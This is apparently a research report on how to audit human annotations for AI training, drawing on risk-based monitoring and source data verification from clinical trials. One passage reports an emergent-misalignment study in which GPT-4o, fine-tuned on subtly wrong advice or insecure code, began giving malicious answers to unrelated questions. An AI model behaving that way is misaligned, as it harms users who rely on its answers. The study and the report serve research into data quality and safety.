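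On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models voted against almost halved the score, to 3.273. Those pairs are presumably the most obvious errors, so this result is hard to explain if cleaning works just by removing wrong labels. Yeh and Li point out that without a set of known errors they can't say how many bad labels a method missed or how many good ones it removed. A committee of reward models will also tend to keep any error that its members share. If they all favour long answers, they will vote to keep the labels of an annotator who always picks the longer one.

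Pairs of responses that are close in quality are the hardest to clean. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted 512 pairs from HH-RLHF by the gap between their reward scores and had GPT-4 judge each pair 12 times. GPT-4's judgments matched the recorded label 83% of the time for the 20% of pairs with the widest gaps, but less than half the time for the 20% with the narrowest. Training on pairs with wide gaps produced better reward models, even with less data. But dropping every close pair also removes the judgments for which people are most useful.

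### Wrong and AI-written demonstrations

The flip-rate formula does not apply to demonstrations, because a bad answer has no opposite to cancel it. Experiments suggest that the effect of bad demonstrations depends heavily on later training.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, inserted realistic mistakes into worked solutions to school maths problems and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data. The model solved 43.6% of test problems within two attempts when trained on correct solutions, but only 13.8% when every solution contained mistakes. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, performance rose to about 60% whatever the share of bad solutions. Even eight very short examples with wrong sums were a good starting point for reinforcement learning, apparently because they taught the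 model the layout of a solution.

This recovery relied on a program that could check the answers. On tasks where no program can check them, a later stage may have no way to correct the errors.

Demonstrations can help even when their final answers are wrong. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 worked solutions with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The model trained on all 1,000 scored higher on two sets of contest problems, with 50.0% against 43.3% on one and 53.3% against 33.3% on the other. The full set was more than twice as large and included more long attempts at hard problems, so the comparison does not show that wrong answers are harmless in themselves.

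An annotator who secretly copies a demonstration from a chatbot might not harm the model. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that AI-written reasoning could train a model better than correct human-written solutions, even when the AI's final answers were wrong. The proposed explanation is that AI text is closer to what the model would already write. But a developer that wanted such text could generate it for much less money and would know which model had produced it. And if the task was meant to capture knowledge or judgment that models lack, undisclosed AI use means the developer doesn't get what it paid for.

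Training a model on wrong advice about one subject can affect its answers on others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad demonstrations, always 6,000 in total. When 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, the model began to give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. With insecure code, the share had to reach 75%. An internal signal linked to such behaviour rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, before ordinary tests detected a problem. In one case, 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo the damage.

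These bad examples came from a model instructed to give wrong answers, so they resemble sabotage more than carelessness. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) has a similar design but is less useful because its abstract and results conflict. In the abstract, the researchers state that performance drops dramatically when 10% to 25% of the data is incorrect, but in the results they call the effect of the same amount insignificant. Two of the three worked for a company that sells training data.

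### What an audit should look for

An audit of preference data should look first for errors that push many labels in the same direction. Likely causes include annotators who always pick the longer answer, a team that has misread the instructions, and people who let the same chatbot choose for them. If the chatbot tends to pick a certain style, its choices will push the reward model towards that style, just as always picking the longer answer pushes it towards length. Agreement rates can hide errors that annotators share, so it is better to check whether one annotator's choices follow length, style or another visible feature much more closely than other people's choices do on similar tasks.

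In demonstrations, the most urgent errors to look for are plausible but wrong answers in subjects where no later training step can correct them. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder for reviewers to notice. They suggest that developers focus on verifying the data used near the end of training.

Random clicking does less damage to the model at low rates, though the developer still pays for worthless labels. It becomes serious when it affects a large share of the data, or when one careless annotator supplies most of the labels on a topic. An auditor should estimate error rates separately for each topic and annotator, because an average over the whole dataset could hide a careless annotator or a badly labeled topic.

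## How can an auditor decide which work to check?

An auditor who can't check everything should probably check a few random items from every annotator and spend the remaining effort where there are warning signs. Sponsors of clinical trials use a similar approach called risk-based monitoring. Tests in trials suggest that sponsors can check much less than they used to with little or no rise in serious errors. But the warning signs have a mixed record, and nobody appears to have tested the method on annotators.

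### How many checks one annotator needs

Suppose that a share q of an annotator's items are bad and that an auditor checks n items at random. Each check lands on a sound item with probability 1 − q, so the chance that at least one check lands on a bad item is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 5% of the items are bad, an auditor who checks 59 has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item. This assumes that the auditor recognises every bad item they check. If they recognise only half, q in the formula falls to 2.5% and they need 119 checks for the same chance of finding one.

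| Share of items that are bad | Checks needed if the auditor recognises all bad items | Checks needed if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 50% | 5 | 11 |

The formula assumes the annotator has completed a very large number of items. If the annotator has completed only 100 items and five are bad, 45 checks are enough.

Checking 59 items from each of 1,000 annotators takes 59,000 checks, and checking 119 from each takes 119,000. If a check takes ten minutes, that is about 9,800 or 19,800 hours of skilled work. Finding one bad item is weak evidence against an annotator, because careful people make mistakes too. If 5% is a normal error rate, 59 checks will turn up at least one bad item from 95% of ordinary annotators. Finding none is more informative, because after 59 clean checks, an auditor who recognises bad items reliably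 can be fairly confident that the annotator's error rate is below 5%.

Estimating the error rate of the whole dataset takes far fewer checks than estimating each annotator's. If 5% of items are bad, 1,000 random checks give a 95% interval from about 3.6% to 6.4%, whether the dataset has a hundred thousand items or ten million. But with 1,000 annotators, that is an average of one check per annotator, far too few to judge any of them.

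### What regulators ask of sponsors

Drug companies used to deal with this problem by checking nearly everything. They sent monitors to every site in a major trial every four to eight weeks, partly because they believed that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted frequent visits and full verification. Academic and government groups visited far less often, some of them only once every two or three years. The FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013) made it clear that companies could also check less if they concentrated on what mattered. The agency acknowledged that there was little evidence for any method of monitoring, including site visits. It recommended that sponsors:

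1. Name the critical data and processes, such as patients' consent, the trial's main outcome and serious side effects. Body weight may not be critical, because a few wrong entries would not change the result.
2. Rate each risk by how likely the error is, how much harm it would do, and how easily someone would notice it.
3. Write a monitoring plan that defines which events lead to extra checks. A site might qualify if it enrols patients much faster than the others or leaves many more forms missing.
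4. Revise the plan as results come in.

Sponsors can also remove a risk by changing the trial's design, which may be better than monitoring it. In *A Risk-Based Approach to Monitoring of Clinical Investigations* (2023), the FDA added that sponsors should watch for unlikely errors that would do great harm and for problems nobody foresaw. It also recommended checking a site soon after its first patients enrol, while mistakes are still easy to correct.

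The ICH E6(R3) guideline, which the European Medicines Agency has applied since July 2025, follows the same reasoning but allows sponsors to rely on central (remote) monitoring alone. The 1996 version allowed this only in exceptional circumstances. Sponsors should set acceptable ranges in advance, and when results fall outside them, find out whether the cause is systemic. They can also enlarge a sample if earlier checks found problems.

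A key risk indicator is a metric that flags a site for attention when it leaves its expected range, while a quality tolerance limit applies to the whole trial, as *Risk-Based Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (2021) explains. *Risk-Based Quality Management* gives an industry working group's examples of both. The indicators include a site's rates of protocol deviations and missing outcome data, and the tolerance limits include a limit on the share of all patients who drop out of contact. The group recommended choosing only two or three tolerance limits.

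*Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites* (Diaz-Montana, Cragg and colleagues, 2019) describes how one trials unit in London used such indicators to decide which sites to visit. Each indicator, or trigger, compared a ratio with a threshold. One fired, for example, if more than 1% of a site's data fields were missing or under query. Each trigger that fired added a set number of points, usually one, to the site's score. Some triggers fired only if a site crossed the threshold at two reviews in a row, which separated lasting problems from temporary ones. Staff met every three to six months to look at the sites with the highest scores and choose which to visit. They could also add points for a general concern, such as a worrying phone call.

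### How well this works in trials

The main evidence for checking less comes from the ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017). The researchers randomly assigned each of 213 sites in 11 non-commercial trials to extensive or risk-adapted visits. Under the extensive plan, monitors compared all data for every patient with the source records.

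Under the risk-adapted plan, monitors of medium-risk trials visited each site after its first one or two patients and judged whether it had noticeable problems. After that, they verified key data for at least half of the patients at sites with problems and at least a fifth at other sites. They also checked every entry for one patient per site to catch systematic errors. In low-risk trials, monitors visited each site once. Under both plans, monitors checked every patient's consent form, except for patients who joined a low-risk trial after their site's only visit.

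Independent auditors who did not know which plan a site had followed then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They found at least one major breach of the rules for 64.2% of patients at extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at the other sites. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the effect of the plan was close to zero. The data were consistent with extensive monitoring lowering the rate by at most 8.2 percentage points. Extensive monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

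This is strong evidence against checking everything, but weaker evidence for risk ratings, because Brosteanu and colleagues did not compare the risk-adapted visits with the same number of random visits. Neither plan kept breaches rare, and there was no sign that visits prevented new ones. The study also left out high-risk trials. Extensive checks may have helped with rare and serious events. Of the serious side effects that sites failed to report on time, 18% were still unreported at the end under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under the risk-adapted plan.

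ADAMON also shows that a sample can fairly represent the whole. Monitors found problems for 62.0% of the patients they checked under the extensive plan and 64.1% of the far fewer they checked under the risk-adapted plan.

The most direct test of whether triggers identify the right sites had disappointing results. In the TEMPER study, described in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (2018), Stenning, Cragg and colleagues used the London unit's trigger scores in three large cancer trials. They paired each of 42 high-scoring sites with a low-scoring site that had a similar number of patients and had been recruiting for about as long. Monitors visited both and recorded serious problems that nobody had already found remotely.

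| Sites with at least one new serious finding | Triggered | Untriggered |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 88% | 81% |
| Without findings on renewed consent | 86% | 60% |
| Without any findings on consent | 69% | 45% |

The seven-point gap on the main measure could easily be due to chance. Most findings concerned consent, and most of those were about patients who had not signed again in good time after an update to the trial's information. This fault was so common that it hid a real difference in other problems. The gap was 26 points when the analysis left out renewed consent, and it deserves some weight because an independent committee had recommended that analysis before anyone saw the results. Even so, 60% of the sites that looked safe had a serious problem other than renewed consent.

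These figures imply that triggers would add little to a small programme of visits. The three trials typically visited fewer than 10% of their sites in a year. If a trial visited the 10% of sites with the highest scores, and the rates in the first row held for all the other sites, it would reach about 11% of the sites with serious problems, compared with 10% for random visits. Without renewed consent, the figure for triggered visits rises only to about 14%.

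One reason for the poor result is that the staff had never tested their triggers before using them. Some never fired and one fired in 79% of assessments, so these did little to distinguish between sites. Only three triggers were even modestly linked to what monitors found: slow answers to data queries, protocol deviations and the staff's general concern. Late forms and fast recruitment, both common triggers elsewhere, showed no clear link.

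Visits may also be the wrong remedy for much of what monitors find. In *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020) reviewed the 312 serious findings from TEMPER and asked trial staff which remedies were practical. They concluded that sponsors could in theory have prevented 98% of these findings or detected them remotely, for instance with a log of patients who still had to sign a consent form again. They call this a best case, since someone would have to pay for all the new procedures.

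Statistical selection did better in a small study. It tests each site's data against the data from all the other sites instead of applying fixed thresholds, and some systems combine the results into a single data inconsistency score. In the study, *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015), a senior monitor visited 21 sites over a year. There were findings at 11 of the 12 sites selected statistically but at only two of the nine comparison sites, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

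The comparison sites had low statistical scores but were not a random sample, since staff in their countries suspected problems there. The tests therefore apparently found problems better than local suspicion did. Most of the findings were minor signs of sloppy practice, and only one site had serious ones. Knott and colleagues published only a short abstract, so it is unclear whether the monitor knew why each site had been chosen.

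*Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 reports on ways to choose which sites to check during a trial. TEMPER was the only controlled study designed in advance to test whether a method sent monitors to the worst sites. Several statistical methods appeared accurate, but they were usually tested on simulated errors or with incomplete information about which sites had problems. The review concluded that no method was yet reliable enough for wider adoption. Regulators had therefore recommended targeted checks before anyone had shown that the targeting worked.

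### A scheme for annotators

An auditor of training data can borrow the regulators' steps but should expect the warning signs to be weak. The critical errors are those that push many labels in the same direction and wrong demonstrations that later training will not correct. The auditor should define these before the first check. Otherwise, trivial breaches of a long instruction manual may turn up in nearly everyone's work and hide the serious ones, as problems with renewed consent did in TEMPER.

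The auditor next sorts the work into strata, groups that are sampled at different rates. Four features seem useful for sorting, though this judgment is based on the conditions of annotation work and not on a test.

| Feature | Check more often when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes of the task | A wrong answer could do harm and no program can check it | The error may survive all later training |
| Vendor | The vendor is new, has had batches rejected, or shares no activity logs | The developer has less other evidence of quality |
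| Annotator's history | The annotator is new or earlier checks found serious errors | Little is known, or what is known is bad |
| Pay scheme | Pay is per task and time limits are tight | Skimming raises hourly earnings |

Combining every level of every feature creates too many groups. Three levels of stakes, three vendors, three kinds of history and two pay schemes already make 54, and some would contain very few items. An auditor can more simply give each item points for its features, as the London unit did for sites, and divide the items into three groups by score. The auditor might start by checking 1%, 3% and 10% of the items in the three groups. These rates are guesses, which the auditor would then revise once the first results show where the errors are.

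Indicators such as speed can then move individual annotators into a higher group. *A key risk indicator approach to central statistical monitoring* describes a large trial that estimated the length of patients' visits from how long the electronic form stayed open. Staff marked sites where visits were less than half the median length, a cut-off they admitted was arbitrary. An auditor could do the same with the time an annotator spends on a task, as long as the tasks compared are of similar length.

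A cut-off based on the median fails if the whole team rushes, because the median falls too. The auditor therefore also needs a fixed limit for the whole dataset, to serve as its quality tolerance limit. For example, the auditor could set the limit at 2% of tasks finished faster than anyone could read both answers, and investigate if the dataset exceeds it. The likely cause would be the pay or the deadline, which singling out the fastest annotators would not fix.

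The rejection rate, the share of an annotator's checked items that reviewers reject, is closer to what the auditor wants to know. But if reviewers look harder at people they already suspect, those people's rates will rise even if their work is no worse than anyone else's. Reviewers should therefore not know who is under suspicion, and the rate should come only from randomly chosen items. The auditor should also require a minimum number of checks before using the rate, since a single rejection in four checks gives a rate of 25%.

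Every annotator should receive some random checks, however good their indicators look. Annotators may learn what the software measures and leave a task open while they do something else, but they can't prepare for a check if they don't know which item it will fall on. Random checks also let the auditor test the indicators. If annotators with warning signs have no more bad items than the others, the indicators are useless and the auditor should replace them. TEMPER needed 42 extra site visits to make that comparison, but an audit of annotators would already collect the data for it.

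New annotators need more checks at the start because someone who has misunderstood the instructions will repeat the mistake until a reviewer points it out. ADAMON's monitors visited medium-risk sites after one or two patients for the same reason.

Checking a small minimum number of random items from every annotator can help an auditor decide whose work to check further. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 annotators are careless and 20% of their items are bad, compared with 2% for the other 900. The auditor checks five random items from each person, 5,000 in all, and recognises every bad one. The auditor will find at least one bad item from about 67 of the careless annotators and 86 of the careful ones. The auditor then checks 30 more items from each of these 153 people and marks anyone with three or more bad items among those 30. This catches about 64 careless annotators and wrongly marks about two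 careful ones.

The two rounds take about 9,600 checks, compared with 59,000 if the auditor checked 59 items from every annotator. They miss about a third of the careless annotators, nearly all in the first round. If the auditor repeats the five checks on the next batch, the auditor will have found at least one bad item from about 89% of careless annotators. Good indicators would speed this up by adding suspects whom the five checks missed, and the only harm from bad indicators would be wasted checks.

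The scheme is less likely to catch someone who rarely takes shortcuts. If 5% of a person's items are bad, an auditor who checks five will find a bad one only 23% of the time. When a few bad items in a task could do great harm, the auditor has to check many of that task's items, no matter who did them.

### Estimating the overall error rate

Checking suspicious work more often makes the dataset look worse than it is. Suppose that annotators with warning signs produced 10,000 of 100,000 items and that 30% of theirs are bad, against 4% of everyone else's. The true error rate is 6.6%. The auditor checks 10% of the suspicious items and 1% of the rest, and gets exactly the expected results:

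| | Annotators with warning signs | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the dataset | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Chance that an item is checked | 10% | 1% |
| Items checked | 1,000 | 900 |
| Bad items found | 300 | 36 |
| Items that each one represents | 10 | 100 |
| Estimated bad items in the dataset | 3,000 | 3,600 |

The auditor has found 336 bad items in 1,900 checks, a raw rate of 17.7%. To correct this, the auditor weights each bad item by the inverse of its chance of selection. An item with a 1% chance represents 100 items, and one with a 10% chance represents ten. If N is the number of items in the dataset and π is an item's chance of selection, the estimate is:

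estimated error rate = (1/N) × the sum of 1/π over all bad items found

In the example, this gives an estimate of 6,600 bad items, or 6.6%. The estimate is unbiased because a bad item with selection probability π adds 1/π to the sum if the auditor checks it and nothing otherwise. Each bad item therefore adds exactly one on average, however often the auditor checks that kind of work.

The uneven sample is only slightly less precise here, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 1,900 checks spread evenly over the dataset. But an even spread would put only about 190 checks on the suspicious work, instead of 1,000. The margins would be wider if most of the checks in a group were of a few annotators' work, since one person's errors tend to be alike.

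Every item must have some chance of selection, and the auditor must record that chance when drawing the sample. If the auditor in the example had checked only the work with warning signs, no weighting could have accounted for the other 3,600 bad items. Items that a reviewer picks by hand because something looks wrong have no known chance of selection. The auditor should investigate them but include them in the estimate only if the random draw also selected them.

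Weighting can't correct for bad items that reviewers miss. If they catch only half, the estimate in the example falls to 3.3%, and a larger sample would make the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. The auditor could double the estimate, but would first need to find out by other means that reviewers miss half of the bad items.

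## What can a label or a demonstration be checked against?

An auditor can check a factual answer against the documents it cites, and can check code by running it. When an annotator only chooses between two answers, the only record to check is the log of the click. The developer can create more records by saving drafts of prose and asking annotators to give reasons for their ratings. Clinical trials have a set procedure for comparing data with records, but it mainly shows whether someone copied the data correctly, rather than whether the data are true.

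### How a monitor verifies an entry

Source data verification (SDV), the monitor's comparison of reported entries with source records, usually goes as follows:

1. Before the trial starts, the doctor in charge at the site defines which records count as source records and where they are, as the European Medicines Agency's guideline requires.
2. The monitor selects entries to check, starting with those that the monitoring plan treats as most important.
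3. The monitor looks for each value in the source record and notes the result.
4. If the two differ, the monitor asks the site to correct the entry or explain the difference.

The third step needs more categories than "right" and "wrong". *Remote Source Document Verification in Two National Clinical Trials Networks* (Mealer, Kittelson and colleagues, 2013) used six codes to classify 5,954 values at five US hospitals. A value could match the source, differ from it, appear on the form but not in the source, be absent from both, match only after the site's coordinator helped to find it, or remain unchecked. The team also agreed in advance when a monitor should stop searching, because otherwise a "not found" result would depend partly on how long the monitor had looked. About 10% of the values differed from the source.

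The direction of the search matters too. A monitor who starts from the form and checks each value against the patient's chart will catch a mistyped blood pressure, but may miss a side effect that nobody entered. To find that, the monitor has to read the whole chart and look for anything that should have been on the form.

To check the data in a UK prostate cancer trial, two data managers filled in 639 new forms from the hospital records (Lane, Davis and colleagues, 2013, *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*). They did not see the original forms, so the existing entries could not influence them, but they needed specialist knowledge to interpret the records. An auditor of preference data could similarly choose an answer before looking at the annotator's label.

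### Reading the record for sense

A form can match the chart even when the visit didn't follow the protocol. Suppose the protocol requires five minutes of rest before a blood pressure reading, but the chart shows that the nurse took the reading as the patient walked in. SDV would not catch this, because the number on the form matches the number in the chart.

Source data review is meant to catch this kind of problem. The *GLOSSARY* from TransCelerate BioPharma, a group of drug companies, distinguishes it from SDV, which it describes as "transcription checking." A reviewer reads the source records to judge whether they are adequate, whether the site followed the protocol and other rules, whether critical processes worked, and whether the responsible doctor was involved and delegated tasks properly. Much of this has no field on the form, so it can't be checked by comparing the form with the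 source records.

Both kinds of check depend on the quality of the source record. Under the guideline, the record should be attributable (it shows who made it), legible, contemporaneous (made at the time of the event), original (the first version rather than a tidied copy), accurate and complete. An annotation log could fail to meet these requirements. Work done from a shared account can't be attributed to a particular annotator, reasons written a week later are not contemporaneous, and a draft history without the deleted passages is incomplete.

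Under the guideline, software should also keep an audit trail, a secure log of who entered or changed what and when. The sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data, because it could then alter them without anyone noticing. To apply this rule, vendors and developers could each keep a copy of the activity log.

### How often do the checkers miss something?

Nobody seems to have measured how accurate source data verification (SDV) is. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 articles, 16 of them with quantitative results. Every assessment compared one method with another, for example by counting the errors that a second check found and the first had missed, and none compared the monitors' findings with the truth. In one study, the researchers treated verification of every value as the gold standard but acknowledged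 that errors remained even then.

The articles also counted different things. Hamidi and colleagues distinguish a discrepancy, where two records differ, from an error, where a value is known to be wrong. If the form gives 140 and the chart gives 150, there is a discrepancy, but either or both numbers could be wrong. Six articles counted discrepancies and seven counted errors. Some gave findings per patient and others per site, and some included only major findings. No two versions of reduced SDV were the same. Monitors often read the full record while verifying values, so the review could not separate SDV findings from source data review findings.

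Because of these differences, Hamidi and colleagues could not combine the results. They also criticise a habit that SDV encouraged, of concluding that data are correct because they were all verified against the source.

An audit of annotators could avoid some of this confusion by stating what the reviewers compared, whether they settled each mismatch, and whether the figures count items or annotators. The auditor could also plant known errors among the items reviewers check. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch about 80% of real errors of the same kind, and the auditor can adjust the estimated error rate to account for the errors they miss. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

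### Source records for training data

Trials sometimes have no separate source record. If staff type an observation straight into the electronic form, the form becomes the source document, as in *Influence of Cooling duration on Efficacy in Cardiac Arrest Patients (ICECAP)*. Most annotation works like this, since the annotator's click or typed answer is the first record of the judgment. An auditor therefore has to look for other evidence, and the evidence available depends on the type of data.

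| Training data | What to check it against | What a successful check shows | Can the auditor get it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | The cited document | The document supports the claim | Usually, if it is still available |
| Code | A test run | The code passes those tests | Yes, by running it again |
| Prose | Drafts and edit history | The text developed in the tool over time | No |
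| Rating with reasons | The written reasons and the answers they describe | The reasons fit the answers | No, except as a new account from memory |
| Bare choice | The log of the act of choosing | This account chose this answer at this time | No |

Unlike the evidence in the other rows, the evidence in the first two does not depend on the annotator. An auditor can open a cited article or run a program months later and may find that the annotator was wrong. Drafts, reasons and logs exist only if the software or the annotator recorded them at the time, so a developer has to decide which ones to keep before the work begins, as a trial site does.

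Written reasons make part of a preference checkable. If an annotator rejects an answer for giving the wrong date for a treaty, the auditor can look up the date. If the complaint is that the answer sounds cold, the auditor can only judge whether its wording might strike a reader that way. The annotator may also have chosen first and thought of the reason afterwards. Still, an auditor can check more in a dataset with reasons than in one without them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) consider it a fundamental flaw that preference data usually omit the difference between the two answers that led to the preference.

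If a log records only the annotator's choice, an auditor can't tell from it whether the annotator had a preference. To learn more, the auditor has to collect more answers, for instance by repeating the question or adding one with a known answer.

### Copied correctly, true, and this person's own work

An entry needs separate checks to establish that it was copied correctly, that it is true and that the right person produced it. The ICON6 cancer trial team made the first two kinds of check when preparing the results for a drug application. According to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, staff looked for copying errors by comparing the paper forms with patients' notes, and the database with the paper forms. Independent experts also reassessed the tumour scans to decide when each patient's cancer had progressed, which tested whether the original judgment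 was right. The copying checks would not have detected invented notes that had been copied faithfully.

In annotation, software does most of the copying, so a program can compare every delivered item with the version in the annotation tool. This is worth doing even if errors are rare. If the tool shuffles the two answers in each comparison and the exported file doesn't record the order, about half of the choices will point to the wrong answer, even if every annotator worked carefully.

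The other two questions are harder. Suppose that a contractor has to answer a user who asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The contractor submits 220 words that advise against regular use and cite two documents. The tool has saved a draft history and a time log. An auditor might find the following:

| Record | What it confirms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
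| Last version saved in the tool | The delivered text lacks a final sentence that told the user to ask a pharmacist | Who removed the sentence, and why |
| First citation, a drug leaflet | It supports the claim that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril | Whether the contractor read it |
| Second citation, a review article | It supports the warning about kidney damage, but puts the risk highest in people who also take a diuretic, which the answer leaves out | Whether the omission is serious enough to reject the answer |
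| Draft history | 90 of the 220 words appeared in a single step | Whether they came from the contractor's notes, a website or a chatbot |
| Time log | The task was open for 29 minutes and on screen for 19 | Who was at the keyboard, and what they did in the other ten minutes |

The first row concerns copying and suggests that someone other than the contractor left out the pharmacist. A reviewer who saw only the delivered text might have blamed the contractor for the omission.

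The citations help in judging whether the answer is true, but they aren't enough. A cited leaflet can be out of date, and an answer can cite good sources for every sentence and still fail to mention a danger to the patient. A doctor or pharmacist would have to read the whole answer and consider what a patient needs to know, much as a reviewer reads a chart for more than its numbers.

The last two rows concern who wrote the answer. The auditor could search for the 90 words online or in the cited documents, but if the search finds nothing, the words could still have come from the contractor's notes or a chatbot. Gradual typing would not have proved much either, because people can retype text from another screen.

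The auditor should record three results for this item rather than a single pass or fail. The pasted passage might be medically sound while the part the contractor typed is wrong. A developer that wants safe medical advice would care most about the second result, while one paying for a doctor's own reasoning would also need the third.

### The rules have to say which help is allowed

If the 90 words did come from a chatbot, whether that was misconduct depends on the project's rules. The auditor is testing whether people followed a protocol, as a clinical trial monitor does when reviewing source records.

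Under the Skywork-Reward-V2 protocol, fewer than 20 trained annotators checked preference pairs using search engines and leading AI models, including ChatGPT and Claude. They had to use a search engine when a task involved checking facts, and had to have an AI model run code when its correctness was in question. They could not rely fully on AI for a label and made the final judgment themselves. Liu and colleagues still count the resulting labels as human annotation.

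The help seems to have improved the labels. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0 across a group of benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this by 0.4 points. Adding AI-written notes on what a good answer needed raised it by 1.1 points, and the full protocol with search and AI tools raised it by 3.2. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise, but the 3.2-point gain is probably real.

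A second comparison is less convincing. On objective questions, people without AI tools agreed with the project's human-verified labels 81% of the time, while AI models guided by human work agreed 87% of the time. But annotators had AI tools available when they made those labels, which gives AI-assisted methods an advantage. The figures measure agreement with the project's labels, not accuracy.

A total ban on AI might therefore simplify an audit but make the factual labels worse. If AI is allowed, some of the Skywork rules would be much easier to audit than others. An auditor can check a search log to see whether an annotator searched, and saved output to see whether the code ran, but it is hard to think of a record that would show whether someone relied "fully" on a model. For many objective questions, an AI model had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect before the annotator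 read it. Some pairs took only ten seconds, and an annotator who agreed with the model that quickly might have recognised an easy case or might not have thought about it.

A developer could replace this rule with one that leaves evidence. For example, annotators could record their own choice first, then consult an approved model inside the annotation tool, and change their choice only if they give a reason. The log would contain the first choice, the model's reply and the final choice, so an auditor could see how often each annotator switched to the model's answer and check the factual reasons. For questions of taste, where a model's opinion may influence people without correcting any mistake, the developer could forbid consulting a model. Neither rule would stop an annotator from asking a chatbot on a phone before making the first choice.

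## How can a preference be checked when there is no right answer?

An auditor can't look up whether a preference is correct, but can test whether the annotator was paying attention. The auditor can show the same person the same pair again, show the pair to several people, or hide gold questions (test items with a known acceptable answer) among the ordinary ones. An annotator can pass any of these checks without judging anything. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) connects the checks with three properties that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff distinguished in 1980: stability, reproducibility and accuracy.

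| Check | Formula | What it measures | Who can pass without judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person again | Pairs answered the same way twice ÷ pairs repeated | Whether one person's choices are stable | Anyone who follows a fixed rule, such as picking the longer answer |
| Several people | (Observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | Whether people share a view | People who share a bias or a chatbot |
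| Gold questions | Gold questions passed ÷ gold questions shown | Attention on easy items | Anyone who spots the gold questions or asks a chatbot |

### Asking the same person again

Researchers rarely ask annotators to judge the same item twice. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting test-retest agreement, the share of repeated items that a person answers the same way both times. Researchers have no accepted rule for how long to wait before showing an item again, and an annotator who sees it again after a few minutes may just remember their first answer.

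Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, turn this agreement into an estimate of care. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and clicks at random on the rest. Random clicks match the other answer half the time. Careful people sometimes waver too, so they contradict themselves with probability δ/2. This gives:

expected agreement = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

If careful annotators never waver, δ is zero, and an agreement of 90% means that the annotator was careful on 80% of pairs.

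The estimate depends heavily on δ, which Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They used 0.02 in their main simulations and tried values up to 0.20. A small test suggests that δ can be much higher. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chatbot answers, ten people compared the same answers to their own past questions again after three days. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better.

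If all ten people were careful both times, δ was 0.64. An auditor who assumed a δ of 0.02 would conclude that they had paid attention to only 37% of the pairs. The sample is very small, and a switch to "about the same" apparently counted as a mismatch, which makes people look less stable than they would in a forced choice. Still, they were judging answers to their own questions, so their preferences should have been fairly clear.

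A high δ also means the auditor needs more repeated pairs. Distinguishing an annotator who is careful on 95% of pairs from one who is careful on 80%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes roughly 150 repeated pairs if δ is 0.02, but about 3,300 if δ is 0.64.

An annotator who always picks the longer answer will agree with themselves every time a pair is repeated. So will one who always picks the answer on the left, unless the software swaps the two answers the second time. Language models can also be very consistent. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports that when the same model labeled 1,000 texts for empathy twice, the two sets of labels scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An annotator who let a chatbot choose would probably look very consistent too, although the study's labels were not preference labels.

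### Repeats compared with expert checks

A developer can instead have an expert label a sample of the pairs and count the matches. Suppose that a share p of people prefer answer A, and that the expert picks A with probability s. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the annotator and the expert will match with probability:

½ + 2η(p − ½)(s − ½)

When p and s are both 70% for a pair, a fully careful annotator matches the expert 58% of the time and a random clicker matches 50% of the time, so agreement with the expert is weak evidence of care. When both are 95%, the careful annotator matches about 90% of the time, and the check works well.

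Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to identify careless annotators reliably. On three of four preference datasets, the expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per annotator, even if they knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. The researchers point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could hire them to do the labelling.

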